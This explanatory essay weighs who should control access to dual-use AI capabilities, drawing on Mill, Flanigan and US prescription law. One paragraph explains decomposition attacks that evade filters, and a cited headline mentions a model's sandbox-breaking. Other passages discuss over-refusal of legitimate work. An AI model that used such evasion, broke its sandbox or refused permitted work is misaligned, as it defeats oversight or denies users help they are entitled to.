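# Who should control access to high-risk AI capabilities: users or intermediaries

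## Who can hold control over a dangerous AI capability

A high-risk AI capability is something an AI system can do that could cause serious harm if someone used it maliciously or relied on it carelessly. Current systems can find software flaws that an attacker could use to break in, answer research questions in virology, and give medical and legal advice specific enough to act on. Most people who want this help have ordinary reasons, but a few intend harm, and others mean well but get hurt. So somebody has to decide who gets the help and on what terms, even if the decision is to let everyone have it.

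The developer is the company that trains a model and sets the conditions of its use; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. The user is the person or organisation that sends requests to the system. Often there is an operator between them, a business that builds a product on the developer's model and offers it to users, such as a clinic with a symptom checker. An intermediary, or gatekeeper, is any party between a capability and the user that has the power to grant, shape or refuse access. Doctors and pharmacists have long filled this role for drugs. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gives the example of laboratories that print DNA to order, which have to screen orders because the same service could supply a researcher or someone building a bioweapon.

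DNA printing is dual use, meaning it can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes, often through the same request. Most of the AI capabilities that worry people are also dual use, which is the main reason it is hard to decide who should control them.

### Two requests

A small company hires a freelance security tester to look for weaknesses in its website. She finds a flaw in the login page and asks an AI system to help her write code to test whether an intruder could get in through it. This is routine work, because many flaws that look alarming turn out not to be exploitable, and the client needs to know which ones to fix first. But a criminal would want the same code, and because she works alone, there is no employer to contact to check her request.

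A patient has a prescription drug at home and asks what dose to take. Perhaps he lost the leaflet, his next appointment is six weeks away, or he has decided that the dose on the label doesn't work for him.

The two cases differ in who bears the risk. The patient's risk is self-regarding, meaning that it falls mainly on the person who chooses it. If the tester is lying about her contract or is careless with her code, she harms the company and the customers whose data it holds. That risk is other-regarding because it falls on people who did not choose it. Refusing the patient for his own good is paternalism, which needs a different defence from stopping someone who might harm strangers. The patient's request can also put others at risk, since he may be asking on behalf of his mother, and careless use of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria for everybody. Still, in most requests one kind of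 risk clearly dominates, and an argument that works for one kind often fails for the other.

### Why the wording of a request does not settle the matter

A developer cannot always tell a legitimate request from a harmful one by reading it. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) opens with the question of which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs the answer, but so does someone who wants to build a virus that antibodies miss, and both would ask in the same words. The tester's request is also ambiguous, because a criminal could copy it word for word, including the mention of her contract.

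Asking for more context does not solve this problem, because the user supplies the context. Developers can train a model to weigh how legitimate a request seems, and they can run a separate filter over its inputs and outputs. Wybitul objects that both methods take nearly all their evidence from the user's own text, which a dishonest user can invent. An attacker may not even need to lie. In a decomposition attack, the attacker splits a clearly harmful question into several that could each pass for coursework, then combines the answers.

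A filter can block a legitimate request, which is a false refusal, or let a harmful one through. Better filters can reduce false refusals somewhat. By Anthropic's own figures, early testing of its Claude Fable 5.2 model produced about 55% fewer blocks than the previous version, and the company describes the safeguards as equally robust, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But even a better filter can't distinguish identical requests. If an honest tester and a burglar send the same text, telling them apart requires evidence from outside the conversation, such as a signed contract or an institution that will vouch for one of them.

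### What a model can do, and who may use it

People arguing about dangerous AI tend to merge the question of what a model should be able to do with the question of who may use that ability. Shevlane separates them with the example of a developer that does not want people using its language model for medical diagnosis. The developer could limit the model's capability by removing medical text from the training data, which would leave it without medical knowledge for every user. Or it could limit access by leaving the knowledge in, vetting users, and turning away anyone who wants to use the model for diagnosis.

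Anthropic did both with a single model in November 2026. During training, it held back gains in certain skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving the design of language models. Help Net Security reports that performance in those skills stayed roughly level with an earlier model. For cybersecurity and biology, Anthropic left the ability in place and controlled who could use it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards in those two fields, meaning measures that make a model refuse certain requests or that block certain requests or outputs. Mythos is available to organisations that apply and pass a check. If the tester asks Fable to help with her login flaw, a filter is likely to catch the request because exploit-writing is on the blocked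 list, and an older model will answer instead.

Nobody knows how to remove every dangerous skill from an AI model cleanly. Capabilities are hard to define and hard to cut out without damaging others, and Wybitul cites evidence that many removal methods hide the knowledge without deleting it. Removal would also take away skills that defenders need, because a model that cannot find security holes cannot help close them. An engineer at Mozilla told Help Net Security that his team had spent the year using successive Claude models to harden the Firefox browser, and that each round had left fewer and subtler bugs to find.

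The distinction also matters when interpreting test results. The UK government's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to crack. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, with a median run taking about 15 hours and costing $168, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. But the institute tested a copy without the public version's guardrails against cyberattacks. The result is strong evidence of what the model can do, but it doesn't measure how much of that capability a member of the public could extract, which depends on how well the safeguards hold.

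Access also comes in degrees. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) divides an access decision into three parts: which component of the model a person can access, what they may do with it (ask it questions, retrain it, inspect its inner workings), and which group they belong to. Sorting people into groups requires checking something about them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes vetting users' identity and trustworthiness, and suggests that applicants could also submit a statement of intended use, much as universities make scientists submit dual-use research plans for approval. A verification programme is a scheme in which a developer checks a user's identity and purpose before relaxing restrictions.

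By late 2026, developers often release their strongest models, or at least the models' most dangerous abilities, to selected users first. Xataka (2026), a Spanish technology site, observes that launching a model used to mean opening it to anyone, and compares the new practice to the phased release of drugs. Google first gave Gemini 4 Argon only to vetted cybersecurity experts, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. About two weeks later, Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Google gave its successor, Carbon, to selected security companies in late October before releasing it more widely, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world*. The head start can be short, and not every model has one. Paying customers got GPT-6.2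 Astra on launch day, as Rojas (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. OpenAI offers a separate model for specialist security work to defenders who join a programme called Daybreak, according to its *GPT‑6 Cyber*.

### Hosted models and downloadable ones

All of these arrangements depend on the developer keeping the model on its own computers. Users send requests over the internet and get answers back without receiving a copy of the model. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms. The developer can see what people ask, close the account of someone who breaks the rules, and withdraw an ability that turns out to be more dangerous than it looked.

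With an open-weight model, the user holds control. The developer publishes the trained parameters, the numbers that make up the model, and anyone can download them and run the model without the developer's permission. Users can then retrain it to remove the safeguards. The developer cannot take the model back or observe what people do with it, and Kembery and colleagues add that one bad release anywhere creates a worldwide risk that lasts indefinitely. Withholding part of a model does not help much. Microsoft researchers published a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its output was often offensive. Shevlane points out that users either could not run it at all or found a substitute for the missing code online and had full use of the model.

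Users control an open-weight model regardless of its developer's preferences, while the developer has final control over a hosted model unless a government overrules it. Hosting also has drawbacks. Kembery and colleagues warn that overly tight access rules prevent valuable uses, slow safety research and concentrate decisions in few hands. Shevlane responds to the concern about concentration by arguing that the developer can run the system while another body, or a government, sets the access rules.

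### Five places where control can sit

**The developer** sees the text of the conversation, the account behind it, and patterns across many requests, which helps it detect someone who splits a harmful question into pieces. It does not see the tester's contract or the patient's blood tests unless someone provides them. It has great power to refuse requests, since one change to a filter affects every user of a hosted model on the same day. Its liability for wrong decisions is much less clear, because courts have rarely had to decide when a developer must pay for harm that a user did with its model, or for a legitimate job that its refusal spoiled.

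**The operator** may know much more about the person than the developer does. A clinic's app can hold the patient's prescription, and a platform for security testers can keep signed contracts on file. The operator can refuse requests that the developer would allow, but it can only permit what the developer permits. It answers to its customers under contract and consumer law, and to the developer, which can end its access.

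**The licensed professional** usually knows the most about the individual case. A doctor can examine the patient, check his kidney function and other drugs, and decline to prescribe. If she makes a serious mistake, he can sue her and she may lose her licence. But she and the pharmacist control only the pills, a limit that AI makes more visible because the patient can get advice about them from a chatbot at any hour. The tester has no real counterpart to the doctor. Private bodies certify security testers, but most countries do not license them as they license physicians, so nobody has a recognised legal power to approve the tester's request.

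**The state, or an independent body** acting under law or by agreement, can examine many developers and may hold intelligence that no company has, but it rarely sees individual requests. It can deny access on a larger scale than anyone else. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI limited a new model to customers approved by the US administration (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Voters and courts can hold a government to account for such decisions, but a tester who loses a contract because of one will seldom get compensation. An independent body's powers and liabilities depend on its founding rules.

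**The user** can refuse only by not asking, or by not acting on the answer. The user is also often the most exposed legally. Breaking into a computer without permission, for example, is a crime in most countries, regardless of the tool used. The tester knows whether she has a contract, but none of the other four can know until she proves it. The patient knows why he is asking and will bear most of the harm if the answer is bad, but he may not know whether the dose is safe.

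## The case for letting users decide

The main argument for letting people make dangerous choices for themselves is much older than AI, and philosophers developed it largely by thinking about drugs and poisons. It usually starts from John Stuart Mill's harm principle. *On Liberty* (1859) argues that society may use force or pressure against an adult only to prevent harm to other people. The adult's own good is a reason to argue or plead with him, but "not for compelling him". Mill wrote that "the individual is sovereign" over his own body and mind, though he excluded children from the rule.

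Under Mill's harm principle, other people may warn a patient who wants to know what dose to take, but they may not stop him, because he is an adult and the body is his. The case of a freelance tester who wants code to probe her client's login page is harder. Society has a say because her code could hurt the client's customers, but a risk to others isn't enough on its own to justify stopping her. In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill points out that whoever wins a competitive examination hurts everyone who sat it and lost, yet people generally accept that the state shouldn't step in.

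### Mill's poison shop

Mill discusses a case very like the tester's in the same chapter. People buy poisons for useful purposes and occasionally for murder. If murder were their only use, Mill says, the state could ban them. Since it isn't, any restriction aimed at murderers also affects everyone else. He warns against citing possible misuse too readily to justify restrictions, because almost any ordinary freedom makes some crime easier.

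Mill's solution for poisons was a label and a register. The state may require the seller to label the drug as dangerous, since no buyer can want to be ignorant of the danger. It should not require a doctor's certificate for every sale, because that would always make poison expensive for honest buyers and sometimes impossible to get. Instead, the seller records the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the buyer's stated purpose. A buyer without a prescription might also have to bring a witness. Mill called this "preappointed evidence", a term he took from Jeremy Bentham. The seller can sell the poison without deciding whether he believes the buyer, who knows that the police can find him if somebody dies of it.

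The tester could accept such a rule, since she would get her code after giving her name and describing the job. But a register only deters people whom the police can catch, and someone who breaks into a company's website may be on another continent and may have registered under a stolen name. A register also comes too late if the harm is very large. If a user asked which viral proteins antibodies recognise in order to build a virus, a record of who asked would help little once an epidemic had started. The register therefore suits the tester much better than it suits the most dangerous biology, and even a convinced follower of Mill should probably want different rules for the two.

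Mill also accepted restrictions on particular people. He thought someone convicted of violence while drunk could be punished for getting drunk again, although ordinary drinkers could not. The AI equivalent is to close the account of anyone who has misused a model and leave everyone else's access alone.

### Soft and hard paternalism

Mill did allow one kind of interference for a person's own good. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may grab him, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky, the bystander should warn him and let him choose.

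Joel Feinberg developed a theory from this example, most fully in *Harm to Self* (1986). Soft paternalism stops people from harming themselves when the choice isn't really theirs, because they are misinformed, confused or under pressure. Hard paternalism overrides a choice that is informed and voluntary. Feinberg accepted only soft paternalism. Arneson (1980), in *Mill versus Paternalism*, quotes the rule from an earlier Feinberg essay: the state may prevent self-regarding harm "only when it is substantially nonvoluntary", or when it has to intervene briefly to establish whether it is. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the example, the man at the bridge speaks only Japanese, so the bystander can't explain the danger. A soft paternalist would hold him until somebody could translate, then let him go if he still wanted to cross.

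The rule would normally allow some interference with the patient who has lost his leaflet, because he is ignorant, but he is asking in order to learn the safe dose. A chatbot that refuses to tell him leaves him at risk without a warning. For the patient who has decided that the labelled dose doesn't work, soft paternalism would let the system ask whether he knows what a higher dose can do to his liver, and look for signs of distress, before it answers. A pharmacist can do this better because she can see his face, and a system that only reads text may miss a person in crisis.

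Some critics doubt that the distinction between soft and hard paternalism can support this argument. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* argues that Feinberg's arguments against hard paternalism are the best available but fail, so a person's right to choose has no automatic priority over her good. Pope, who also defends hard paternalism under certain conditions, objects that Feinberg stretched the word "soft" to cover interference that is really hard. This objection has some force, because nobody who asks a chatbot about a drug is perfectly informed, and if the standard for a voluntary choice is high enough, almost any foolish choice will fall short of it. A soft paternalist therefore needs an independent standard for how much understanding is enough.

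### Refusing a drug and taking one

Jessica Flanigan, a philosopher at the University of Richmond, proposes that this standard be the one doctors already apply when a patient refuses treatment. *How to Regulate the Right to Self-Medicate* (Roberts, 2020) reconstructs the argument of her book *Pharmaceutical Freedom* (2017) using two diabetic patients. Frida's doctor recommends insulin, but she dislikes the schedule it would impose and prefers to try diet and exercise. The doctor has to respect that, even if he thinks she is endangering herself. Karl's doctor recommends diet and exercise. Karl knows he won't keep it up and would prefer insulin, but his doctor won't prescribe it and no pharmacist will sell it to him without a prescription. Both patients are competent, have heard the advice and want to act against it, but only Frida is allowed to.

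The argument runs as follows:

1. A competent adult who understands the risks may refuse treatment against medical advice, even if she may die as a result. This is part of the doctrine of informed consent.
2. Three reasons support the doctrine. Patients who trust their doctors not to coerce or deceive them tend to do better. A patient knows better than her doctor how a treatment fits into the rest of her life. And people have authority over their own bodies even when they use it badly.
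3. Each of these reasons applies just as well to a decision to take a drug.
4. So anyone who accepts informed consent should also accept a right to take a drug without a doctor's permission.

In *Prescription requirements* (2012), a reply to three critics, Flanigan says she aims to show that prescription rules are too paternalistic to be consistent with the value of medical autonomy. Her argument doesn't depend on patients choosing well. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, a 2017 debate hosted by a libertarian think tank, includes her example of Steve Jobs, who put off surgery for pancreatic cancer for nine months and later hinted that he regretted it. Flanigan thinks it would have been wrong to force or trick him into the operation. If bad judgement doesn't take away a patient's right to refuse treatment, she sees no reason why it should take away his right to use a drug.

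She would keep some safeguards for patients. Regulators would still test drugs and certify the good ones, but they could no longer ban the rest. Fraud and false labels would stay illegal. Pharmacists would keep some dangerous drugs behind the counter so that they could check whether a buyer was competent. A chatbot that followed this model would give the patient the dose, the warnings and doctors' usual advice, and then let him decide.

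The parallel looks quite different for the tester, because the system at risk isn't hers. The website's owner is the one entitled to permit or refuse an attack on it. The tester's authority comes from her client's consent, much as a surgeon's comes from the patient's. Refusing to help a tester who has that consent also frustrates the client, who has chosen to have its own system tested. She has no autonomy claim without it, and even a willing client can't fully consent on behalf of the customers whose data it holds.

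### A right to refuse and a claim to be supplied

The most common objection to the parallel between informed consent and self-medication is that refusing treatment only requires other people not to interfere, while taking a drug requires somebody to provide it. A tenant can refuse to let a painter into her flat, but this doesn't entitle her to have it painted. Quong (2022), in *On Flanigan's Pharmaceutical Freedom*, argues that a person can coherently endorse informed consent and deny a right to self-medicate.

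Flanigan replies in Cato Unbound that she asks for less than the objection supposes. She claims only that the government should not punish a willing seller for dealing with a willing buyer, not that anyone owes patients cheap drugs. She compares banning such sales to banning doctors from performing abortions, which restricts the right to end a pregnancy even if the law never threatens the woman herself. That seems right as far as it goes, but Quong thinks her premises commit her to more than she acknowledges, including the view that patients may sometimes take medicines without paying the full price. If so, her modest version of the right is hard to maintain.

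The objection has more force against AI users than against Karl. A pharmacist might be willing to sell Karl his insulin if the law let her. A developer that blocks exploit code on its own initiative is an unwilling seller, and Mill's principle is about compulsion. Flanigan agrees that doctors may decline to take part in treatments they object to. Christina Sandefur of the Goldwater Institute, who takes her side in the Cato Unbound debate, says that a drug company may hold a product back until it thinks the product is ready. Flanigan elsewhere argues that pharmacists should have a legal duty to sell to everyone whatever they sell to anyone, but that claim is much more demanding and needs its own defence.

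The autonomy argument is strong against a law that forces a developer to refuse users, but weaker against the developer's own policy. The tester could use it if the US administration kept her off a list of approved customers. If a company doesn't want her business, she has to argue that its market position leaves her nowhere else to go, which is an argument more about concentrated power than about autonomy.

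### How well people judge the risk

Many of Flanigan's critics doubt that patients understand enough to choose. In the Cato Unbound debate, Craig Klugman, a bioethicist at DePaul University, warns that people misdiagnose themselves, combine drugs that don't mix, miss the early signs of a bad reaction, or take the same substance twice under two brand names. He adds that advertising sways even doctors, who prescribe more of a company's drugs for months after a sales visit. Alison Bateman-House, of New York University, cites reporting that many cancer patients don't know whether their disease is curable. She says that invoking autonomy when you can't ensure that people are informed means abandoning them.

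Flanigan replies that if patients are too ignorant or irrational to decide to take a drug, they can't be trusted to refuse one either, and the critics would have to give up informed consent. Doctors and officials have biases too. The system itself may cause some of the ignorance. Anomaly, reviewing *Pharmaceutical Freedom*, describes this as learned helplessness, in which people who rely on regulators to screen their medicines have little reason to learn about them.

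Flanigan seems to have the better argument on consistency, but the two kinds of patient differ in practice. Frida refuses insulin after a doctor has explained to her what might happen, while someone who buys the drug alone may have spoken to nobody. Roberts, who is sympathetic to Flanigan, shows why publishing the risks isn't enough. He imagines a hiker, Clive, at an unsafe bridge. A certification board lists the bridge on its website, and the owner mentions the danger in its published accounts, but Clive has read neither and doesn't know the bridge is unsafe. Bateman-House asks how requiring the pharmacist to explain the risks to every buyer would be less of a burden than requiring a prescription.

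A chatbot could greatly reduce the burden by explaining a drug interaction in plain words when the patient asks and answering follow-up questions. That would address Clive's problem better than a leaflet does, provided the explanation is correct and the patient has mentioned his other drugs. A standing notice that the system is not a doctor helps much less.

Somebody also has to check the information. Teira, in a 2018 review of *Pharmaceutical Freedom*, points out that certification would be as slow as approval is now, because the trials take years. Until they finished, patients would depend on the manufacturer's claims. They could sue if it lied, but proving the lie would require evidence that only a long and expensive trial can supply. He notes that honest British drug makers asked for regulation in the 1930s because fraud prosecutions did so little to stop makers of fake remedies. A patient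 who relies on an AI developer's claims about the accuracy of its medical answers would have much the same problem.

These doubts mostly damage the claim that patients choose better than experts would. *Is Visiting the Pharmacy Like Voting at the Poll* (2022) argues that Flanigan can't rely on that claim anyway, because she treats people as competent in the pharmacy and incompetent in the voting booth, and that her case stands or falls with the argument from rights. Flanigan too considers the rights argument the stronger one. Roberts adds a caution: if self-medication proved catastrophic for large numbers of people, the rights argument would itself become hard to believe. (The evidence on whether prescription rules make people safer is disputed.)

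A security tester's expertise gives only limited support for letting her decide. She understands the technical risk better than almost anyone who might refuse her, but a skilled criminal understands it too, and other people bear the harm if she makes a mistake.

### When the drug harms somebody else

Flanigan accepts limits on what people may take when their choices harm others. Anomaly reports that she treats antibiotics as a clear case for regulation, because resistance harms people who had no say. Her test is whether a lack of rules would predictably lead people to seriously harm others without their consent. Anomaly compares such conduct to firing bullets into the air over London to celebrate the New Year.

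The code the tester wants could seriously harm strangers in the wrong hands, so this concession means that Flanigan's own theory allows some control over it. The nearest pharmaceutical case is Sudafed, a decongestant that people also bought to make methamphetamine. Bateman-House recounts in Cato Unbound how state authorities moved it behind the counter and limited how much anyone could buy. Flanigan, one of the firmest defenders of user choice, accepts that such a system could track drugs with criminal uses, which puts her close to Mill's register on dual-use goods.

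She and her critics disagree about how much counts as harm to others. Bateman-House asks whether a patient harms other people by stockpiling a medicine, or by running up hospital bills that taxpayers share. Klugman would count the cost of sending an ambulance to a driver who wore no seat belt. If effects like these are enough, hardly any choice is self-regarding, because nearly every illness burdens someone else. It seems better to count only serious harm that falls on particular people without their consent. The patient's question about his own blood pressure tablets would then be self-regarding, but a request for help taking leftover antibiotics for a cold would not.

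Once a request can seriously harm others, the autonomy argument establishes only a presumption against restriction. Deciding whether to override it requires estimating how many of the people who send the tester's request are criminals, how much the answer adds to what they could already do, and how many honest testers a restriction would obstruct. Bateman-House's rule from public health is to choose the least restrictive measure that works. Under that rule, checking the tester's contract is better than refusing her, and recording her request without checking the contract is better still if a record would deter enough of the criminals.

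### Reasons that do not depend on autonomy

Even someone who thinks autonomy is overrated may still want users to decide, because users know things that nobody else does. In her opening essay for Cato Unbound, Flanigan argues that a doctor can say how likely a side effect is, but whether the risk is worth taking depends on what the patient wants from his life. A mild tremor matters more to a violinist than to a night watchman. This argument supports deferring to the patient on questions of value, but not on questions of fact, such as how well his kidneys clear the drug, which he may not know without a blood test. The tester's private knowledge that she has a contract only justifies giving her an easy way to prove it, not letting her decide, because a criminal can claim to have a contract too.

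Blame can also make gatekeepers too cautious. Sandefur argues that the Food and Drug Administration, the US drug regulator, suffers when it approves a bad drug but not when it delays a good one, so all its incentives favour delay. Flanigan thinks the harm of delay is also easy to overlook, because people who die waiting appear to have died of their disease. Klugman offers the counterexample of thalidomide, which in the 1950s and 1960s caused birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide but in only 17 in the United States, where the agency had not approved it at the time. Flanigan even says that regulators who withhold drugs kill patients. Anomaly doubts this, because building codes and traffic laws also lead to some deaths that would not otherwise have happened, and he thinks it more sensible to compare whole systems by their results.

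AI developers have a version of the same bias. If a criminal uses a model to steal from a hospital's network, the news will name the developer, but if the tester gives up after a refusal and someone later exploits her client's flaw, nobody will trace the break-in to the refusal. The bias should be weaker than a regulator's, though, because a developer loses paying customers when it refuses too much. It probably most affects people like the tester, who need something unusual and bring in little revenue. The patient is one of millions with similar questions, so a developer will notice if it frustrates them.

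Identity checks also reduce privacy. Mill thought his register would not seriously hinder honest buyers, but he considered only the trouble of obtaining the poison. A person who has to show identification before asking about HIV drugs or an addiction may decide not to ask. For the patient, this harm is large compared with the benefit, because an identity check doesn't make the dose any safer for him. A check can serve its purpose for the tester, but it also creates a risk Mill's buyer didn't face, because her contract names her client and her request reveals that the client's website has an unfixed security flaw. Record-keeping also tends to expand. Bateman-House observes in Cato Unbound that people feared drug registries at first and then came to see them as normal, so that by 2017 every US state tracked opioid prescriptions.

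### From advice to action

So far the patient has only asked for information, and rights to information are stronger than rights to things. Mill wrote that "whatever it is permitted to do, it must be permitted to advise to do," since people who may run a risk must also be free to talk it over. In the Cato Unbound debate, Sandefur quotes the US Supreme Court's view that "information is not in itself harmful", and Flanigan objects to restrictions on drug advertising because a censor can't know in advance which facts will help whom. On this view, a state that let the patient take his tablets but forbade a chatbot to discuss the dose would be respecting the weaker right and restricting the stronger one.

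Mill's one doubt concerned advisers who profit from what they recommend. He could not decide whether the law should tolerate gambling houses merely because it must tolerate gamblers. He was more willing to let the state impose conditions on sellers of alcohol, who have a financial interest in drunkenness. A chatbot that earned money whenever a patient bought a particular drug would raise the same concern. That is a reason to regulate the payment, which can be done without taking away the patient's right to ask.

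The case for free information assumes that a person hears the advice, thinks about it, perhaps asks somebody else, and then decides whether to act. An AI agent can remove most of those steps. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, broke into the UK institute's simulated network, which is far more than describing how a break-in works. Someone who asks an agent to do this needs a right to the act itself, because a right to information doesn't cover it.

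A patient may well have a claim to order a drug through an AI agent. If he is entitled to take the drug, he is entitled to have an agent order it, just as he could send his brother to the pharmacy. The agent gives him no new right, so if the law requires a prescription, the agent needs one too. A tester may likewise hand part of her work to an agent if her contract would let her use a subcontractor. In both cases, the user's claim to act through an agent is as strong as the user's claim to act directly.

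People publish code, teach with it and argue about it as they do with other text, but a computer can also run it directly. Asking how much skill and work remain between the output and the harm seems more useful than asking whether the output counts as speech. An attacker who has an explanation of why a login page is weak still has much of the work to do, but one with a finished script has very little left, so a security tester's claim to the script has to rest on her client's permission, which the AI developer hasn't seen.

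## How prescription medicine divides control

Prescription rules let a doctor overrule a competent patient, which Jessica Flanigan objects to, but the doctor controls only part of the decision. In the United States, the regulator approves the product, the prescriber matches it to the patient, the pharmacist checks the prescription, and the patient consents. The patient normally gets the drug only if all four agree.

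Suppose a company has developed a new tablet for high blood pressure, and the patient who asked about his dose will take it.

### From the maker to the patient

The first control is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which requires a company to show in trials that a drug is safe and works for a stated condition. The agency also reviews the label, including its doses and warnings. It relies on evidence about groups of people and does not assess individual patients.

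Under federal law, a drug needs a prescription if people can't use it safely without a licensed practitioner's supervision (U.S. Code, *Exemptions and consideration for certain drugs, devices, and biological products*). This may be because the drug is toxic or otherwise harmful, is hard to take correctly, or is safe only alongside other measures, such as regular blood tests. A drug also needs a prescription if the FDA approved it only for supervised use. Almost all new drugs start out on prescription, according to *The FDA and Plan B*, a legal history of the rules (Reilly, 2006).

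The doctor decides whether a drug suits a particular patient. The FDA doesn't supervise that choice, and the doctor may even prescribe the drug for a condition that isn't on the label. A doctor's refusal has much less force than the FDA's, because the patient can go to another doctor, while a drug that the FDA has rejected stays off the market for everyone.

The pharmacist checks that the prescription is genuine and that the dose makes sense. She may fill a written prescription, a spoken one that she promptly writes down and files, or a refill that the prescriber has authorised. If she sells the tablet without any of these, the law treats it as "misbranded", the same offence as selling a drug under a false label. A prescription drug's label must carry the words "Rx only". A company that prints them on a drug that doesn't need a prescription also commits misbranding, so it can't decide on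 its own to require one. Even free samples have to go through a prescriber, who signs a written request that the company keeps for three years.

The patient decides whether to consent to treatment. Groban (2024), writing for the California Supreme Court in *Himes v. Somatics, LLC*, explains that a doctor must tell him the risks of the treatment, the risks of going without it and its chance of success. The patient then weighs those risks against his own hopes and fears. Once he is at home with the tablets, nobody else controls how he takes them, so he can skip a week or take twice the dose.

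### Who decides that a drug needs a prescription

Congress wrote the prescription test into law in 1951, after a fight over who should apply it. Reilly notes that in the early 1930s Americans could buy any drug except narcotics without seeing a doctor. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required adequate directions on drug labels, and the House committee that recommended it wanted to make self-medication safer, not to restrict it. But the FDA's *Drugs and Foods Under the 1938 Act and Its Amendments* recounts that within two months the agency was identifying drugs that no label could make safe to use unsupervised, including the sulfas, an early group of antibacterial drugs. The FDA let makers omit the usual directions if they sold a drug only on prescription.

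Drug makers were left to choose which drugs to sell only by prescription, and they restricted many safe ones because they earned more that way. In 1944 the FDA defined which drugs qualified, but each maker still applied the definition to its own products. Makers classified drugs differently, and a pharmacist who followed the wrong classification risked breaking the law.

Representative Carl Durham and Senator Hubert Humphrey, both pharmacists, proposed that a federal official draw up a list of prescription-only drugs. When a congressman asked at the House hearings how the official would decide, Oscar Ewing, who ran the agency that then contained the FDA, replied that it was "just a matter of someone's judgment". He admitted that he could list even aspirin if he found it dangerous and the courts upheld him. Drug companies attacked the plan, and the House removed it from the bill. The Durham-Humphrey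 Amendment instead defined prescription drugs in the statute and left manufacturers to decide first whether their drugs met the definition. The FDA could take enforcement action against those who got it wrong.

In 1962 Congress gave the FDA the task of approving new nonprescription drugs, and power over the decision moved to the agency. A maker that wants to take its drug off prescription now has to persuade the FDA. Plan B, an emergency contraceptive, shows how badly this can go. Three years after the maker first proposed selling it over the counter, the agency still had no final decision. Among its stated concerns was that teenagers might have more sex and use fewer condoms, and many observers suspected that the real obstacle was the Bush administration's opposition to abortion. Reilly argues that the FDA may consider effects on behaviour only if they are reasonably probable, and that these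 weren't. (The agency allowed sales to adults without a prescription later in 2006.)

The makers had a financial interest in how they classified their drugs, and the agency was exposed to political pressure. Putting the test into a statute limited both problems somewhat, because a court could check a classification against it, but someone still had to apply the test to each drug.

### The pharmacist's second check

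A pharmacist who dispenses a blood pressure tablet mainly protects the patient from a mistake. Opioid painkillers and amphetamines can also harm people who were never prescribed them, because some patients sell them on and a few doctors write prescriptions for anyone who pays. The law classes these drugs as controlled substances and gives the pharmacist a stronger duty.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose of issue of prescription* (1971), a prescription for a controlled drug is valid only if the practitioner wrote it for a legitimate medical purpose in the usual course of practice. The practitioner is responsible for prescribing properly, but the pharmacist who fills the prescription has a "corresponding responsibility". An order written outside normal treatment or authorised research doesn't legally count as a prescription. Both the practitioner who wrote it and a pharmacist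 who knowingly fills it face penalties.

A pharmacist who doubts a prescription usually starts by phoning the prescriber. Pharmacy Times' *Be Aware of Corresponding Responsibility* says that filling the prescription is usually appropriate if the call settles all her concerns. The call may not settle them if she knows the patient is addicted, has altered prescriptions before or is collecting them from several doctors. The doctor's insistence doesn't protect her if she knows the prescription is bogus, since the doctor may be part of the scheme.

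The second check is useful because the pharmacist may have evidence the doctor lacks. A doctor who sees one patient with back pain may have no reason for suspicion, while the pharmacist may have three prescriptions for the same patient from three doctors. She can't examine his back, though, and the penalties for filling a bogus prescription may also make her refuse someone in real pain. The word "knowingly" gives her some protection, because an honest mistake doesn't make her guilty under this rule.

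### The learned intermediary doctrine

Liability follows a similar division. The maker of an ordinary product usually has to warn its users about the product's dangers. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, US courts let makers of prescription drugs and many medical devices meet that duty by adequately warning the prescriber. Reed Smith (1998), a law firm that defends drug companies, traces the idea to a 1948 New York case, *Marcus v. Specific Pharmaceuticals*. A federal appeals court coined the name in *Sterling Drug v. Cornish* (1966), which the drug company lost.

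Maxine Cornish took a drug called Aralen every day for about four years from November 1958, and it permanently damaged her retinas. According to the opinion in Syfert's *Sterling Drug, Inc., a Corp. v. Maxine F. Cornish*, a British journal first described this side effect in October 1959. In 1960 Sterling added it to the product card its sales representatives gave doctors, but there was evidence that doctors didn't regularly consult those cards. Sterling wrote to all doctors about the danger only in January 1963, a month after Cornish had stopped taking the drug. The jury awarded her $110,000, which the trial court reduced to $80,000.

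Sterling argued that it had no duty to warn about a reaction that only a few unusually sensitive people would have. Courts had accepted this argument for some goods sold in shops, partly because a warning to people with an allergy doesn't help a buyer who doesn't know she has one. The appeals court answered that the buyer of a prescription drug has a doctor, "a learned intermediary between the purchaser and the manufacturer". A doctor who knows the symptoms can watch for them and stop the drug before the damage gets worse. So the phrase first appeared in an argument for a broader duty to warn, although drug companies now mostly use it to argue that they had no duty to warn the patient. Sterling also blamed Cornish's doctors for not keeping up with the literature. The court rejected this because Sterling was liable, whatever the doctors had done, if it had failed to make reasonable efforts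 to warn them.

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics that publishes influential summaries of US law, included the doctrine in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). Section 6(d) requires a maker to give reasonable warnings to the health-care providers who are in a position to reduce the risk. The maker must warn the patient directly if it knows, or has reason to know, that no provider will be in that position.

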